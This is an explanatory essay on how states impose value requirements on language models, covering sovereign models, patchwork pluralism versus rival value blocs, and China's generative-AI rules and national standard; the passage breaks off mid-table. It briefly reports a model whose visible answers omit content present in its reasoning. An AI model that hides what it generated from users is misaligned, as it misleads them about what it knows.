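# National value requirements and sovereign AI models: a patchwork of local alignment or rival blocs

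## How a model comes to have values, and where a state can change them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other chatbots run on such models. People ask them about immigration, abortion and their own governments, and some states have begun to set rules for the answers. China's 2023 regulations require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). In the United States, White House budget director Russell Vought told federal agencies to write truthfulness and ideological neutrality into their contracts for language models (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). Both are *value mandates*, meaning a state's legal or contractual requirements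 about which values or viewpoints a model's outputs express or avoid.

Many governments also back a *sovereign model*, a language model built or controlled within the country to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition of the term. The degree of control varies a good deal. The Thai and Swedish models that the paper counts as sovereign, for example, started from Llama 3, a model made by the American company Meta.

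*Alignment* usually means making an AI system behave in line with human values or intentions, but humans disagree about what those should be. A developer can train a model to defend open borders, to oppose them, or to present both cases without taking a side, and each model would be aligned with some people's values. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) ask who decides what counts as harmful, and with what mandate. OpenAI has written that if it trained models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of the social good, it would end up ruling on morality at a very broad level.

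To measure a model's values, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, start from questions that call for a normative judgement. Whether a country should stop immigration is such a question; what the current immigration rate is, is not. They then define a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, stay neutral on, or oppose it:

$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,], \qquad s \in \{\text{support}, \text{neutral}, \text{oppose}\}$$

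Here θ is the model, T is the topic, x is a question about the topic, and y is the model's answer. The formula describes what a model tends to write, whether or not it has convictions.

When a user asks a chatbot to describe a national leader's record, the answer depends on which facts the model includes, such as dates, laws and wars, and on whether it presents a crackdown as a crime or as the return of order. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared models' descriptions of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements differed between models from different regions and between languages within a single model.

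A state or a developer can change the answer about the leader at several stages, or *control points*: the pretraining data, the post-training, the developer's written instructions, the output filter, and permission to reach users. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a model is not neutral even before post-training, because pretraining already gives it the norms and omissions of the text it learns from.

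### Pretraining data

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts each next word well. The resulting model can continue any passage but does not yet behave like a chatbot. It often serves as a *base model*, which others train further to make their own products.

At this stage, how the model describes the leader depends on what people have published about the leader. If most of the available writing in a language is praise, the model will probably continue a text in that language with praise. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found an effect in that direction when they gave a small model extra pretraining on news scripted by the Chinese state.

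A state can directly regulate the collection of training data. China's national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), bars a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes harm to the national image. Whoever reviews a sample of the source decides whether a frank account of a leader's failures falls into that category.

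Outsiders can check little of this unless the developer publishes the training data, and for most commercial models that data is not public. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) covers open-source models with public training data and reports that the pretraining collections held 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as the post-training sets.

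The effects of pretraining are also hard to undo. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four versions of a model were pretrained on text that differed in how it portrayed AI systems, then given identical post-training. The versions trained on more positive portrayals stayed better aligned than the baseline. The experiment tested only portrayals of AI, and the effect may not be as strong for portrayals of presidents. Still, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a more general finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases what earlier fine-tuning taught, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust.

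### Post-training

Post-training follows a model's initial training on large text collections and shapes how the model answers, refuses and judges. It usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which a grader preferred one. Both steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, which is why Lin rejects the idea of a removable layer.

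Bhatia and colleagues followed small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both steps, asking them 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics and using GPT-4o to classify the stance of each answer. Most of the change in stance came from the example answers. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and an older OpenAI model, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca instead, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, and support for immigration rose by 0.15. Alpaca's makers designed it to teach general instruction-following, so a value shift of this kind can happen without anyone intending it.

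Preference optimisation with standard data changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance. It shifted the models' stances once the researchers built pairs whose answers differed in stance. A state that wants a particular account of its leader would therefore do best to put that account in the example answers or, failing that, to supply preference pairs whose answers take different stances on the leader.

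*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) scored the tone of text that language models generated about 290 public figures, including US presidents. Chatbots wrote more warmly about left-of-centre figures than right-of-centre ones. Models without chat training leaned the same way but much more mildly, so post-training probably increased a slant already in the data. Models deliberately tuned to one political side showed the slant they were tuned for.

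States' demands here range from instruction to disclosure. China's State Administration for Market Regulation tells providers to give their annotators, who label training examples, rules based on its list of risks. Vought lets American agencies ask a vendor about its post-training and any change it made to comply with a foreign government's regulation. He also advises them, where practicable, not to demand the model's weights.

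How far a later developer can reverse post-training depends on access to the model's weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Only the company that owns a closed model can attempt to reverse its post-training. The best-known test case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025. Lin describes one line of work that retrained it on factual answers to questions it used to refuse, and another that located and removed the weights most associated with censorship. In both cases, researchers reported fewer refusals and largely intact abilities.

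Even with open access, some changes are hard to spot. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted keywords in the reasoning and the answers for 99 heavily censored topics, including criticism of Xi Jinping, and in nearly all cases the reasoning contained more of them. Some of that drop could be ordinary condensing, since an answer normally leaves out part of the reasoning. But a user who sees only a smooth summary of Xi's career has no way to know that the model also generated the awkward parts.

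### The developer's written instructions

Developers also steer models with a *system prompt*, plain-language text that the company places ahead of the user's message in every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. One line in it can change how the model answers a question about a leader. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval.

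The system prompt is the easiest control point to change and to change back. The users caught the line only because xAI publishes its system prompts. When a company keeps its prompt secret, outsiders can only guess at it from the model's answers. Vought's list of things an agency may ask a vendor about therefore includes system prompts.

Some companies publish a document on how their models should behave and train the models to follow it. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes through system messages or because of local laws. That promise matters for a *localised model*, a foreign developer's model that someone has adapted to one country's language, law or norms. OpenAI has been piloting one for students in Estonia, with local curricula. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation to affect language and tone,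 but not the substance or balance of facts. If a law forces an omission, the answer must include a notice of what type of information is missing and why.

If the company keeps its promises, an Estonian pupil and an American pupil should get the same facts about the leader in different words, and a pupil in a country that bans criticism of the leader should see a notice where the criticism would have been. A state could object to the notice as much as to the criticism.

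### Output filters

An output filter is separate software that checks the user's question, the model's answer or both, and blocks or replaces what breaks a rule. Filters are also common outside China. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), a user of the ChatGPT website sees an answer only if a second OpenAI model has not flagged it. On political topics, such as China's leader, the official DeepSeek app can even replace an answer with a stock phrase after it has begun to appear.

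Noels and colleagues devised a rough test to tell filters from fine-tuning. They asked 14 models to "Tell me about [Person X]" for 2,371 political figures and sorted the refusals. An error message, or the same sentence in reply to many different names, suggests a filter, while varied wording suggests fine-tuning. DeepSeek and Google's Gemini produced errors, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT used canned sentences. With its default filters on, Gemini refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, so heavy filtering does not by itself show that a state is involved.

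The researchers counted silent omissions separately, defining them as failures to mention a merit or crime that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. They concede that most of the models are Western, so this measure may exaggerate omissions by the others. A model may also refuse to answer only because it has little information about the person.

Public weights allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can run the model outside the company's website. *R1dacted* (2025) did this with QwQ-32B, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found minimal censorship in the downloaded copy and much stricter behaviour on the official site. For closed models, the evidence is only indirect. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, reported that Qwen3 Max returned server errors to sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter caught the questions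 before they reached the model.

Anyone who can run a model's weights can run them without the filter. China's standard partly addresses this by requiring even models that run on a user's own device to include a keyword check that updates when the device goes online. This requirement applies to providers who serve the Chinese public, so it does not cover a copy on a server in Nairobi.

### Permission to reach users

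A state can also restrict access to a model without changing the model itself. In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's content after prosecutors alleged that it insulted President Erdoğan, modern Turkey's founder Kemal Atatürk, and religious values, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The order covered about 50 posts, according to a lawyer cited in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). It made the posts harder to see from inside Turkey, but Grok stayed available there and its weights were not altered.

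China requires more before launch. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must first pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator then audits the models' answers. This lets it influence every earlier stage of development, because a company that needs the permit will change whatever it must. Pan and Xu note that after a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that one company had dropped questionable data sources and that others had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

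Chinese training text and weaker skills do not seem enough to explain the reticence of models from China without such pressure. Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the models from China refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the others at most 2.8 percent. If the training text were the whole explanation, switching to English should have closed most of the gap, but it closed only a small part. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against a general lack of skill. Pan and Xu warn that a comparison of this kind cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

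A permit applies only within the country that issues it. A developer abroad who uses an open-weight Chinese model does not have to file in Beijing and gets no Chinese filter, but inherits the data choices the original company made, and the post-training it did, with the permit in mind.

### Rules on storage and on danger

A state can regulate a model heavily without changing its values. Rules on data storage govern where data is kept and who may see it. The Chinese standard includes such rules alongside its value rules. For instance, providers should keep safety-annotation data in isolated storage. Rules on dangerous capabilities cover what a model could help someone do, such as build a weapon. The European Union's AI Act comes close to this type where it requires developers of powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

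The leader's record helps to distinguish these rules from a value mandate. If two models differ only in how they judge the leader, and one fails a rule because of that judgement, the rule is a value mandate, whatever its title. Both models can comply with a rule on isolated storage, so that rule is about something else. Rules about truth are harder to classify. The Chinese standard lists "false and harmful information" among violations of socialist values, and under the American principles, models should put historical accuracy first. Either rule could simply require correct dates, or it could require one side's version of history, depending on who checks the answer.

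## What patchwork pluralism requires, and how a value bloc differs

If many states and developers use these control points, a question about a leader, a marriage or an island will get different answers in different places. Some alignment researchers would welcome a version of that. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue for one at length in *Societal and technological progress*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own name. Their central image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large quilt.

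A *patch* is a jurisdiction or community whose models follow its own values. *Patchwork pluralism* is the view that AI should follow different values in different communities, with shared rules for managing conflict between them. Leibo and colleagues call their version the appropriateness framework because they judge a model by whether its behaviour suits the setting rather than whether it matches human values in general.

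### Why they doubt that people would ever agree

Leibo and colleagues begin by identifying an often unstated assumption in a lot of alignment research, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free of bias and coercion, would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had spent longer growing up together. If the axiom is true, today's disagreements are mistakes that better thinking would clear up.

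The paper compares the convergence axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines rather than trying to refute it. Geometers can keep Euclid's axiom and describe flat surfaces, or replace it and describe curved ones, and both systems are consistent. The choice depends on which system suits the job, and Leibo and colleagues think that assuming convergence is a bad choice for AI that has to work among people who disagree.

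Their most direct reason is that some disagreements persist. Christians believe in an individual soul, which Buddhists deny. Societies disagree about whether it is fair to share goods equally or according to need, effort or rank, and more education has not settled this. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the axiom concerns ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. But developers have to release models under actual conditions, where these disagreements remain.

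The philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished "thin" moral principles, such as avoiding harm, from the "thick" morality of a particular culture, with its own ideas of honour, duty or piety. Leibo and colleagues also argue that people inside a culture cannot reliably tell the two apart, because breaking an essential rule and breaking a silly one bring the same punishment. Engineers who write down a few supposedly neutral principles will therefore include some of their own customs without noticing. If they install those principles everywhere, they risk coercing everyone who reasons differently.

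On this account, working arrangements such as courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise keep a society together. People go along with them for different reasons. One driver respects the law, another fears the police, and a third has never thought about it. Leibo and colleagues would therefore have AI researchers ask "How can we live together?" before they ask how to align AI with human values.

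### Four principles

*Contextual grounding* means giving a model enough information about where it is and whom it is talking to. One case where this matters is taarof, the Iranian system of ritual politeness, which Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) studied in *We Politely Insist*. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time," and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. A model that misses the custom accepts the free ride. When the researchers wrote their prompts in Persian instead of English, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3's accuracy in situations that call for taarof rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent, without any retraining. The model evidently had much of the knowledge already, and prompting it in Persian brought that knowledge out. Leibo and colleagues admit that grounding reduces privacy, because the useful details about a user's situation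 are often personal data.

*Community customization* lets the people who use a model shape its norms, within limits set by the wider society. Leibo and colleagues compare an assistant for corporate tech support with one for comedy writers. A mildly offensive joke may be fine in a comedy script but not from tech support, so a single model that serves both has to suit the stricter setting and ends up bland. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which shares one author with the earlier paper, develops the idea. An online community could set how strict the AI agents in its space are, much as volunteer moderators do on Reddit, and a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity.

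*Continual adaptation* means that a model's norms keep changing in response to approval and disapproval. OpenAI has done something like this by hand. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, it surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec where their views differed from its policy. But the company decided which feedback to act on, and it rejected some proposals, including custom political content, as too risky.

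*Polycentric governance* spreads decisions over users, app developers, platforms and regulators. In a homework app, for instance, the pupil might choose the language, the school might set the tone, a regulator might limit what the app may store, and the base model's developer might keep a ban on help with weapons. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast this with a "values chokepoint", where whoever trains the model fixes one set of values before anyone else can adapt the model. They cite China as a state that openly steers values from the centre.

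Communities in a patchwork can share a base model. Leibo and colleagues explicitly allow many specialised models to branch off from one general model, whose developer maintains the basic safety limits.

The principles also don't give the state any special claim to choose. The paper's communities include trade unions, religious groups, environmental campaigns, indigenous peoples and social media platforms, and they overlap. The state appears mostly as one regulator among several and as the body that runs the courts. A national value mandate therefore needs further justification. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes a case where the difference between the state and its communities matters. OpenAI was adapting ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates through further post-training, so that it would speak the local dialect and respect Emirati law. One person involved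 told the news outlet Semafor that it should also "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". Using the dialect is clearly contextual grounding, but the political line is customization by a government, which may or may not suit the people who live there.

### Customs and moral errors

The most serious objection to patchwork pluralism is that in some moral disagreements one side is wrong. On an online forum where Leibo and colleagues posted a version of their essay, one reader wrote that some practices are "moral atrocities full stop" and that outsiders should push back against a community that treats them as part of its culture. Slavery is an example, since few people today would say that its defenders just had a different custom. And if a model tells a girl that she may not refuse the husband her family has chosen, her neighbours' agreement does not seem to make the answer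 a good one.

Leibo and colleagues reply that pluralism has limits. They accept widely held condemnations of extreme acts, such as war crimes, and procedural rules that let different groups coexist. They defend these as human inventions that protect coexistence, without claiming that they are timeless truths. They also distinguish disagreements that better information could resolve from those that come from incompatible ways of life. They argue that even if the content of norms varies, researchers can still rigorously study which methods of settling conflict work.

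Another reader defended coherent extrapolated volition, arguing that it acts only where human values already agree. Leibo and colleagues answered that somebody has to measure where values agree, and that this person also belongs to a culture. To someone from a different culture, the result may look no different from imposed agreement. Leibo and colleagues also reject the idea that values are fixed inputs, since they think institutions and norms help produce people's values.

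This is a good argument for modesty among people who would write one moral code for the world, but it does much less for the girl in the example. A cruel practice can be stable, and a theory that aims mainly at preventing destructive conflict gives little reason to oppose a practice that threatens no neighbour and starts no conflict. It would help her to be able to use another model, or to object to this one and have it changed.

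### Five tests for a patchwork

Leibo and colleagues offer design principles but no checklist for judging existing models. Five tests follow from their argument, some more directly than others.

The values should *fit the people served*, which takes more than agreement with the government's position. This requirement comes from the principles of contextual grounding and community customization. Researchers can check it, at least roughly, by comparing a model's answers with survey answers from the population or a group within it.

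People should be able to *choose another model or leave*. Leibo and colleagues do not state this requirement, but Laukkonen and colleagues write that groups which set their own values for a model depend on members being able to "freely fork and exit". Forking means copying something and taking the copy in a new direction. They have communities and professional bodies in mind, so applying the test to a country is an inference. It is also a demanding test for a country, which is much harder to leave than an online group. eWeek reported that OpenAI planned to keep offering its standard ChatGPT in the Emirates, adjusted for Emirati law, alongside the local version, which would partly meet the test.

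*Dissent should be able to revise the values*. The paper's principle of continual adaptation depends on feedback, including negative feedback, and Leibo and colleagues want feedback channels that resist manipulation. Their concern was powerful AI systems. Extending the requirement to governments is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because people will not report an answer as wrong if the report could get them arrested. Testing the model alone will not show whether dissent can revise the values. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a developer can train a model to represent many views and then surround it with an interface and a feedback system that reward agreement.

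*Spillovers should be limited*. A spillover is an effect of one patch's value choices on people or models in another patch. This test is an inference that goes further than the paper. Leibo and colleagues accept that communities press their norms on outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to bake a cake for a same-sex wedding, and they want institutions to manage such claims instead of simply rejecting them. They do rule out dominance, in which one patch becomes powerful enough to threaten the whole. Limiting spillovers even when they fall short of dominance makes sense for AI because models are so easy to copy. Unlike a baker's refusal, which affects the shop's customers, an open-weight model can carry its developer's choices to users in countries the developer never considered.

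Finally, *shared rules should handle conflict between patches*. This requirement is the core of the paper, but most of its examples are set inside a state that can enforce a ruling. No court has general authority over what two countries' models output about each other. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest new forms of arbitration between differently aligned AI agents, and coordinating bodies like those that set standards for the web.

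Shared rules also limit how much the communities in a patchwork can differ. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) notes that some decisions, such as a common safety policy, require people to converge on one answer. Leibo and colleagues see the same difficulty in preventing human extinction from AI. Nearly everyone favours that in the abstract, but communities will disagree about which sacrifices are acceptable and who should make them, and each has a reason to leave them to the others.

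### Value blocs, uniformity and how to tell them apart

A *value bloc* is a group of countries whose models take their values from one dominant supplier or alliance and are set against those of another group. Under this definition, ten countries that use the same supplier's values do not form a bloc if no other group opposes them, and two countries whose models contradict each other are not blocs if each chose its own values.

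A third possible outcome is uniformity. Countries might put their own names on a few shared base models, add their own languages, and still end up with nearly the same values. Those values would probably lean toward the views of Western, liberal and educated people, since Laukkonen and colleagues cite research showing that models over-represent those views by default. They also cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found that standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like the spread of human opinion.

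Two comparisons can distinguish a patchwork from value blocs. One is between models built on the same base for different countries, and the other is between models built on different bases for the same country.

| Outcome | Same base, different countries | Different bases, same country | What the differences follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | Values differ | Values are similar, except where communities differ | Local opinion |
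| Value blocs | Values are similar within a bloc | Values differ if the bases come from rival suppliers | The issues that divide the two sides |
| Uniformity | Values are similar | Values are similar | Very little |
| No pattern | Varies | Varies | Choices by individual developers |

Grouping by country is therefore evidence of a patchwork, but not proof. Models within a country could have similar values because its people share those values, or because a value mandate gave developers no choice. The tests on fit, choice and dissent are needed to distinguish these explanations. A real patchwork should also show some grouping by community within countries.

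Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, tried something close to this using the United Nations. Four models received the texts of 5,555 contested resolutions that the General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. The prompt told them not to represent any country and asked them to support, oppose or abstain. The simplest way to compare a model *m* with a country *c* is an agreement score over the *N* resolutions on which both took a position:

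$$S_{mc} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{v=1}^{N}(y_{mv}-y_{cv})^2}{4N}$$

Here *y* is 1 for support, 0 for abstention and −1 for opposition. A score of 1 means the two always voted the same way, and 0 means they always took opposite sides. On this score, a model that supports nearly everything will resemble any country that does the same, so Chupilkin also used a standard method from international relations that places every voter on a single scale and gives more weight to the resolutions that best separate countries.

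On that scale, for 2001 to 2025, all four models were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. The three American models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, were closest to Russia, and the Chinese model, DeepSeek, was closest to France. On the simple agreement score, China was the permanent member closest to the American models and farthest from DeepSeek.

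These models clearly did not vote with their home governments. Chupilkin argues that this is because many resolutions combine popular aims with disputed legal or political terms, and models with no national role tend to approve the aims. For example, all four supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which passed by 187 votes to 2 with the United States against. The American models were fairly close together on the scale and apart from DeepSeek. But DeepSeek was the only Chinese model and opposed 44.8 percent of all the resolutions, so it is hard to say whether its nationality contributed to the gap.

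The study used one English prompt and one answer per resolution, and it covered only resolutions that had passed. It also sorted models by where their developers are based, so it does not show how models group by the countries they serve.

A sharper test for blocs is to keep a policy the same and change who endorses it. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), Chupilkin found that the endorsing state or bloc clearly affected how models judged a policy. If value blocs exist, models from each side should rate a policy more highly when their own side backs it, and models in smaller countries should favor policies backed by the side of the supplier they depend on.

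### Etiquette, where local answers can coexist

Taarof is an example of an easy case. Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested five models on 450 role-play scenarios. Where taarof was expected, the models behaved correctly 34 to 42 percent of the time. The best model did about as well as people with no Iranian background, who scored 42.3 percent, while native Persian speakers scored 81.8 percent. Ordinary politeness was not enough. A standard classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent of its answers in taarof situations were correct by Iranian standards.

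Further training on Persian text apparently did little to change Llama 3's manners, which suggests that models trained in different languages can still behave alike. The resulting model, Dorna, scored 40.7 percent on a test of taarof, the Persian etiquette of ritual politeness, slightly below the original. Training on taarof itself worked considerably better.

If developers fixed this everywhere, models would group by country, and nobody outside Iran would have much reason to object. A Canadian whose assistant thanks the driver and accepts the ride loses nothing when an Iranian's assistant insists on paying. Neither answer implies that the other is false. A shared rule would still be useful in cases such as a model translating between an Iranian seller and a Canadian buyer, but it would only have to settle whose manners apply. OpenAI's policy on localised models allows such differences, since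 it lets localisation change language and tone.

### A disputed border, where each answer denies the other

South Korea controls a group of small islands that it calls Dokdo and that Japan claims as Takeshima. If a Korean model calls the islands Korean and a Japanese model calls them Japanese, each answer implies that the other country's claim is wrong. Unlike differences in table manners, these answers conflict because the islands cannot belong wholly to both countries.

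Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested Korean, Chinese, Japanese and American models on this dispute and three others. Each model got 16 questions on the islands, one for each combination of four languages and four formats. The Korean model, Bllossom, backed Korea in 12 answers and Japan in one, and the rest were neutral or unusable. When asked in Japanese, it backed Korea in two of four answers and Japan in one. The Japanese model was split between the two claims, so only the Korean model clearly favored its own country. The models were small and are now old, and 16 questions is not many.

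Patchwork differences can also appear within a single model. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced an early benchmark on territorial disputes and found that multilingual models gave different territorial information depending on the language of the question. Two neighbours who asked the same chatbot who owns an island, each in a different language, could get different answers.

Even the natural compromise, having every model say that the islands are disputed, contradicts South Korea's position. South Koreans can see that answer as a concession, even if it looks neutral to people in California. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), GPT-4's description of Dokdo as disputed helped prompt Korean efforts to build sovereign models that would reflect the national account of history. The appropriateness framework does not resolve this conflict, especially since Leibo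 and colleagues also treat standards of evidence as local norms.

Even so, the Dokdo dispute is not a case of value blocs, because South Korea and Japan each have their own claim and both are allies of the United States. It would be a sign of blocs if models in uninvolved countries started to favor one claim depending on who supplied them.

Answers about Crimea could more easily follow that pattern. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, compares Russian and Ukrainian coverage. On the 2014 referendum, the Russian articles reported 96 to 97 percent support for "reunification". They gave the region's leader, Sergey Aksyonov, his official title, while the Ukrainian articles called him the head of a "puppet government". Such articles can end up in training data. If a model in a third country called Crimea Russian because its base model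 came from Russia, and a neighbour's model called it Ukrainian because its base model came from the West, the difference would reflect their suppliers' positions.

A local answer can cause conflict even when only local users see it. In 2025 Mexico sued Google over the name "Gulf of America", which Google Maps showed to users in the United States after an order by President Trump (Associated Press, *Mexico sues Google for labeling Gulf of Mexico as 'Gulf of America'*, 2025). President Claudia Sheinbaum argued that a country's sovereignty extends only 12 nautical miles from its coast, so the United States could not rename the whole gulf. Texas Public Radio (2025) reported that a Mexican court ordered Google to restore the original name, but this was a ruling by one country's court, not a rule that both countries accept.

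A shared rule for borders is possible in principle. Models everywhere could describe who controls a territory, who claims it and on what grounds, without judging whose claim is right. OpenAI's localisation policy comes close, since it keeps the balance of facts the same everywhere. However, OpenAI makes an exception for legal compliance, so a government that wants a different answer can pass a law requiring it. It could also pay for a sovereign model, which OpenAI's policy would not cover.

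## China's rule that AI uphold core socialist values

In July 2023, seven Chinese central government agencies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. Article 4 requires everyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values".

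The Communist Party has promoted the core socialist values since 2012 as a list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Few governments would object to these words. Article 4 does not include them, but it does list content that a service must not generate, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, and the promotion of terrorism. Article 5 encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content but does not require it. Engineers who have to comply therefore work mostly from a list of prohibited content.

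The rest of Article 4 deals with discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and transparency. Much of it would look familiar in other countries' AI rules.

### Whom the Measures cover

The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those provided through a programming interface, so a small company that builds a homework app on someone else's model is also a provider. Companies, universities and research institutes are exempt as long as they don't offer the technology to the mainland public. A bank in Shanghai could run an uncensored model for its own analysts without breaking the Measures. A Chinese developer that served only customers abroad would also be exempt, but the large developers serve both markets and have little reason to train a separate model for each.

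Article 9 makes a provider responsible for output as its producer, so a chatbot company cannot argue, as a social media company can, that a user wrote the offending content. When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and spreading the content, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities.

If a foreign service doesn't comply, Article 20 lets the regulator call on other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it. Pan and Xu date the blocking of ChatGPT to February 2023, before the Measures existed. A patchwork should let people choose another model, which blocking makes difficult in China.

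The draft the regulator published in April 2023 was stricter than the final text. It covered research and development as well as public services, required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final text exempts research, calls for "effective measures" to improve accuracy, and sets no deadline for retraining. The agencies also replaced the draft's own scale of fines with references to existing laws. The clause on socialist values changed only slightly. The draft required the content to reflect the values, while the final text requires the service's providers and users to uphold them.

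The official purposes of the Measures are the healthy development of the technology, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens (Article 1), with equal emphasis on development and security (Article 3). On this view, a chatbot that undermines the political system is a security problem, much like one that leaks personal data. That argument is reasonable for terrorist propaganda but much weaker for a frank answer about a leader's record, and the Measures do not explain what danger such an answer creates. Pan and Xu give a simpler explanation, describing the Measures as an extension of China's existing censorship system, in which companies do the censoring and the state punishes those that do too little.

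### Eight prohibitions under one heading

The State Administration for Market Regulation has turned Article 4 into requirements that companies can test against. Its national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since November 2025 and lists 31 risks. They cover content that violates core socialist values (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial violations (five), violations of other people's rights (seven), and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice (two).

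Most states restrict at least some of what the eight items cover. Many make it a crime to promote terrorism or ethnic hatred. Other countries also have rules like the item on violence, obscenity and pornography, though many allow pornography for adults.

Three items protect the political order:

- inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, and harming the national image
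- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability

Each of these includes something that other governments also prohibit. Almost any state will prosecute people who plan an armed uprising, for example. But the wording covers much more. A model's answer setting out the case for multi-party elections in China could count as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, depending on who reads it. An accurate account of a famine could count as harming the national image, and the standard makes no exception for accuracy.

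The remaining two items, "false and harmful information" and anything else that laws and regulations prohibit, could fall on either side.

Because all eight are under one heading, readers cannot tell from a high "socialist values" score alone whether a company's model is good at refusing to praise terrorists or good at protecting the Party.

### From the rule to a test

The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, which companies are not strictly obliged to follow. But according to its introduction, the standard is meant to support the filing, testing and evaluation of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that needs its filing accepted has a strong reason to comply.

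The standard's first requirements cover training data. The company must test a random sample from each source against the 5 percent limit on illegal or "unhealthy" content before collection, and another sample afterwards. Because a whole domain name can count as one source, this limit can remove a lot of harmless text. If a Hong Kong newspaper has 100,000 articles online, including recipes and football results, and the reviewers object to 6 percent of them, the company can't train the model on any of them.

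Data from sources that pass is then filtered. Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand after filtering, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. An automated check covers at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of what it checks must be acceptable. Companies that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, and Hong Kong and Taiwan count as foreign for this purpose.

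The company also needs to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight socialist-values risks and at least 100 for each of the nine discrimination risks. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so the company chooses what the other 7,500 cover.

Finally, the company builds three banks of test questions and updates them monthly. These are the smallest banks and samples that the standard's assessment method allows:

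| Question bank | Questions in the bank | Questions in the test | Required result | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks | 100 |
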